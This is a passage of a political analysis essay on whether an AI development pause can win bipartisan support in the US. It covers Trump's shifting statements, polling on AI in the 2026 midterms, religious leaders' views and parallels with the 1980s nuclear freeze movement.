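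Several Republicans are also hostile to the AI industry. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, helped lead the effort. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote a bill on testing advanced AI, and both joined Murphy in sponsoring a bill to keep AI companions away from children. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, both signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence.

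Elmore, PauseAI's American organizer, sees these shifts as a sign that a pause is becoming acceptable. *Overton window shift amnesia* cites Mitt Romney, the 2012 Republican presidential nominee, who called AI extinction risk "our highest and most urgent national priority" in June 2026. But Romney has left the Senate and is a longtime critic of Trump, so many Republican voters are unlikely to follow his lead. Elmore also cites a post by Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, who wrote "Yes" above a passage saying that development should stop if the companies' warnings are true. Sacks may have been mocking the companies more than endorsing a halt, since he later dared them to slow down on their own.

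Religious leaders can reach voters in both parties. Newsweek reported that Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, published in May 2026, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October, according to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, and that the world needs institutions to put ethical principles into practice. In May 2025 the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump about AI. They supported AI that helps cure diseases but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than humans and that nobody can control.

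In his October speech, Pope Leo supported oversight of AI, which someone could favor without wanting a pause. The American Catholic bishops went further on nuclear weapons in 1983, when they supported agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new systems.

Sanders has also spoken at a "Pro-Human" gathering, a label that suits both conservatives worried about families and progressives worried about jobs. But most alliances between left and right concern children, state powers or the influence of large companies, rather than a pause. In 1982, by contrast, a Republican senator, Mark Hatfield, was a leading sponsor of the nuclear freeze resolution. One Republican sponsor of an AI pause would help campaigners more than several more Republicans who dislike chatbots.

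### Trump moves from "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's position has changed several times since September 2026. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with six AI companies, and on October 4 he announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early November he was open to some guardrails. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, though he still opposed robust regulation.

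Trump has mainly changed what he says about the danger, while consistently opposing a slowdown. Reagan's language also softened before his policy did, under pressure from voters. Trump has reason to feel similar pressure, because only 31 percent of adults in the September AP-NORC poll approved of his handling of AI. However, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a later survey that put his overall approval at 36 percent, so the low rating may have little to do with AI itself.

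### Do voters take their cues from party leaders?

Political scientists' standard explanation is that an issue becomes partisan when party leaders publicly take opposite sides on it. Most people have little time to study policy, so they rely on signals from politicians they already trust. Supporters of both parties tend to agree while their leaders do. If the leaders split, the supporters who follow politics most closely move apart first, and others follow as the issue becomes part of party identity. American opinion on climate change divided in roughly this way after the 1990s.

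Interviewing for the September poll began ten days after Trump's "hoax" remark, two days after he rejected global regulation at the United Nations and one day after Sanders and Casar presented their bill. The theory would predict a partisan gap after such clear signals, and the poll found one of 22 points. But Pew's survey shows that the parties were already moving apart in February, so the events of September cannot have started the change, and a single poll cannot show whether they widened the gap.

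Other evidence suggests that Republican voters have not simply followed Trump. More than half of them thought AI was developing too fast just after he had dismissed the danger and rejected a slowdown. Most Republicans who voted in November also opposed a new data center in their area, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). A new data center affects voters' power bills and neighborhoods, so they need less guidance from politicians to form an opinion. They have much less direct experience of superintelligence, so party leaders may have more influence on their views about it.

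Trump has also sent mixed signals. A Republican who heard about the accord and the guardrails could conclude that some concern about AI is compatible with supporting him. Opinion would probably divide along party lines faster if he went back to calling the danger a hoax while Democrats in Congress tried to pass a pause.

### How much did AI matter in the midterms?

Support for restraint is broad. In late September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 91 percent of adults considered AI guardrails important and 86 percent favored independent safety standards even if they slowed development. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another survey from that month, in which 58 percent of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports that 81 percent of likely voters in closely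 contested states and districts preferred guardrails to no regulation.

Such polls do not measure how much people care. A small group that votes on one issue can influence an election more than a large group that merely has an opinion about it. Suppose 60 percent of voters want stricter limits on AI, but only one in 50 of them would change their vote over it. That would shift 1.2 percent of the vote. If 10 percent wanted looser limits and one in five of them would change their vote, that would shift 2 percent.

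The nuclear freeze movement had this weakness. Senator Alan Cranston built his campaign for the 1984 Democratic nomination around a freeze and dropped out after a poor result in New Hampshire. Most of his rivals also supported a freeze, and voters who favored one had other reasons to prefer those rivals.

AI ranked well below the leading issues in 2026. An AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, held from October 8 to 12, asked which issues were among the most important to their vote. The economy was at 85 percent, health care at 69, the Iran war at 64 and AI at 35, EconoTimes reports. Other pollsters found a similar order:

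- Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reports that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote.
- Gallup found that the economy, health care and Iran led voters' priorities (Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Thirty percent called data center construction extremely important, compared with 47 percent for Iran.
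- When voters had to name a single top issue, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves roughly three in ten for every other subject combined.

Elmore wrote in June that Americans rank the danger of AI above abortion and guns. Even if that is right, AI could still be far from the top of voters' concerns. In April, only 6 percent of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues, with almost no difference between the parties (Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026)). They may have changed their minds after September's alarm and November's results.

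The issue looks stronger in exit polls. CBS News found that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. This is compatible with Gallup's 30 percent, because voters can call many things a major factor, while Gallup counted only those who chose "extremely important".

Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, and in Ohio they helped elect Sherrod Brown. But Brown also won heavily among people who thought the economy was doing badly (CBS News, 2026), so it is hard to say how many votes the data centers changed. Republicans who opposed data centers still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

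Pause campaigners have one advantage in that few voters are likely to oppose them strongly. Gun control has broad support too, but it faces millions of gun owners, some of whom vote on that issue alone. Only 8 percent of Americans think AI is developing too slowly, and few of them are likely to choose a candidate for that reason. The determined opposition comes from companies and investors, whose money did little to help their candidates in November. Politicians who support restraint therefore risk losing few votes, even if they gain few. That could change if a pause threatened people's jobs or retirement savings.

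### The cost of belonging to neither party

Cross-partisan issues are harder to vote on. A Republican worried about AI had little reason to switch parties in November, because half the country trusted neither party to deal with it. If one party clearly supported a pause and the other opposed it, worried voters could choose between them, and AI would probably rank higher among their concerns. Voters had such a choice on the nuclear freeze in 1984, and Walter Mondale, the candidate who supported it, lost.

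Losing Republican support would be especially damaging to a pause. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, so they can hold hearings and bring bills to a vote without Republican help, much as House Democrats did for the freeze in 1983. But overriding a veto by Trump would require Republican votes, as the test ban did. Democrats who want a law have a reason to start with Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, which already has a sponsor from each party. Those who mainly want an issue for the 2028 presidential election could do better by forcing Trump to veto something stronger.
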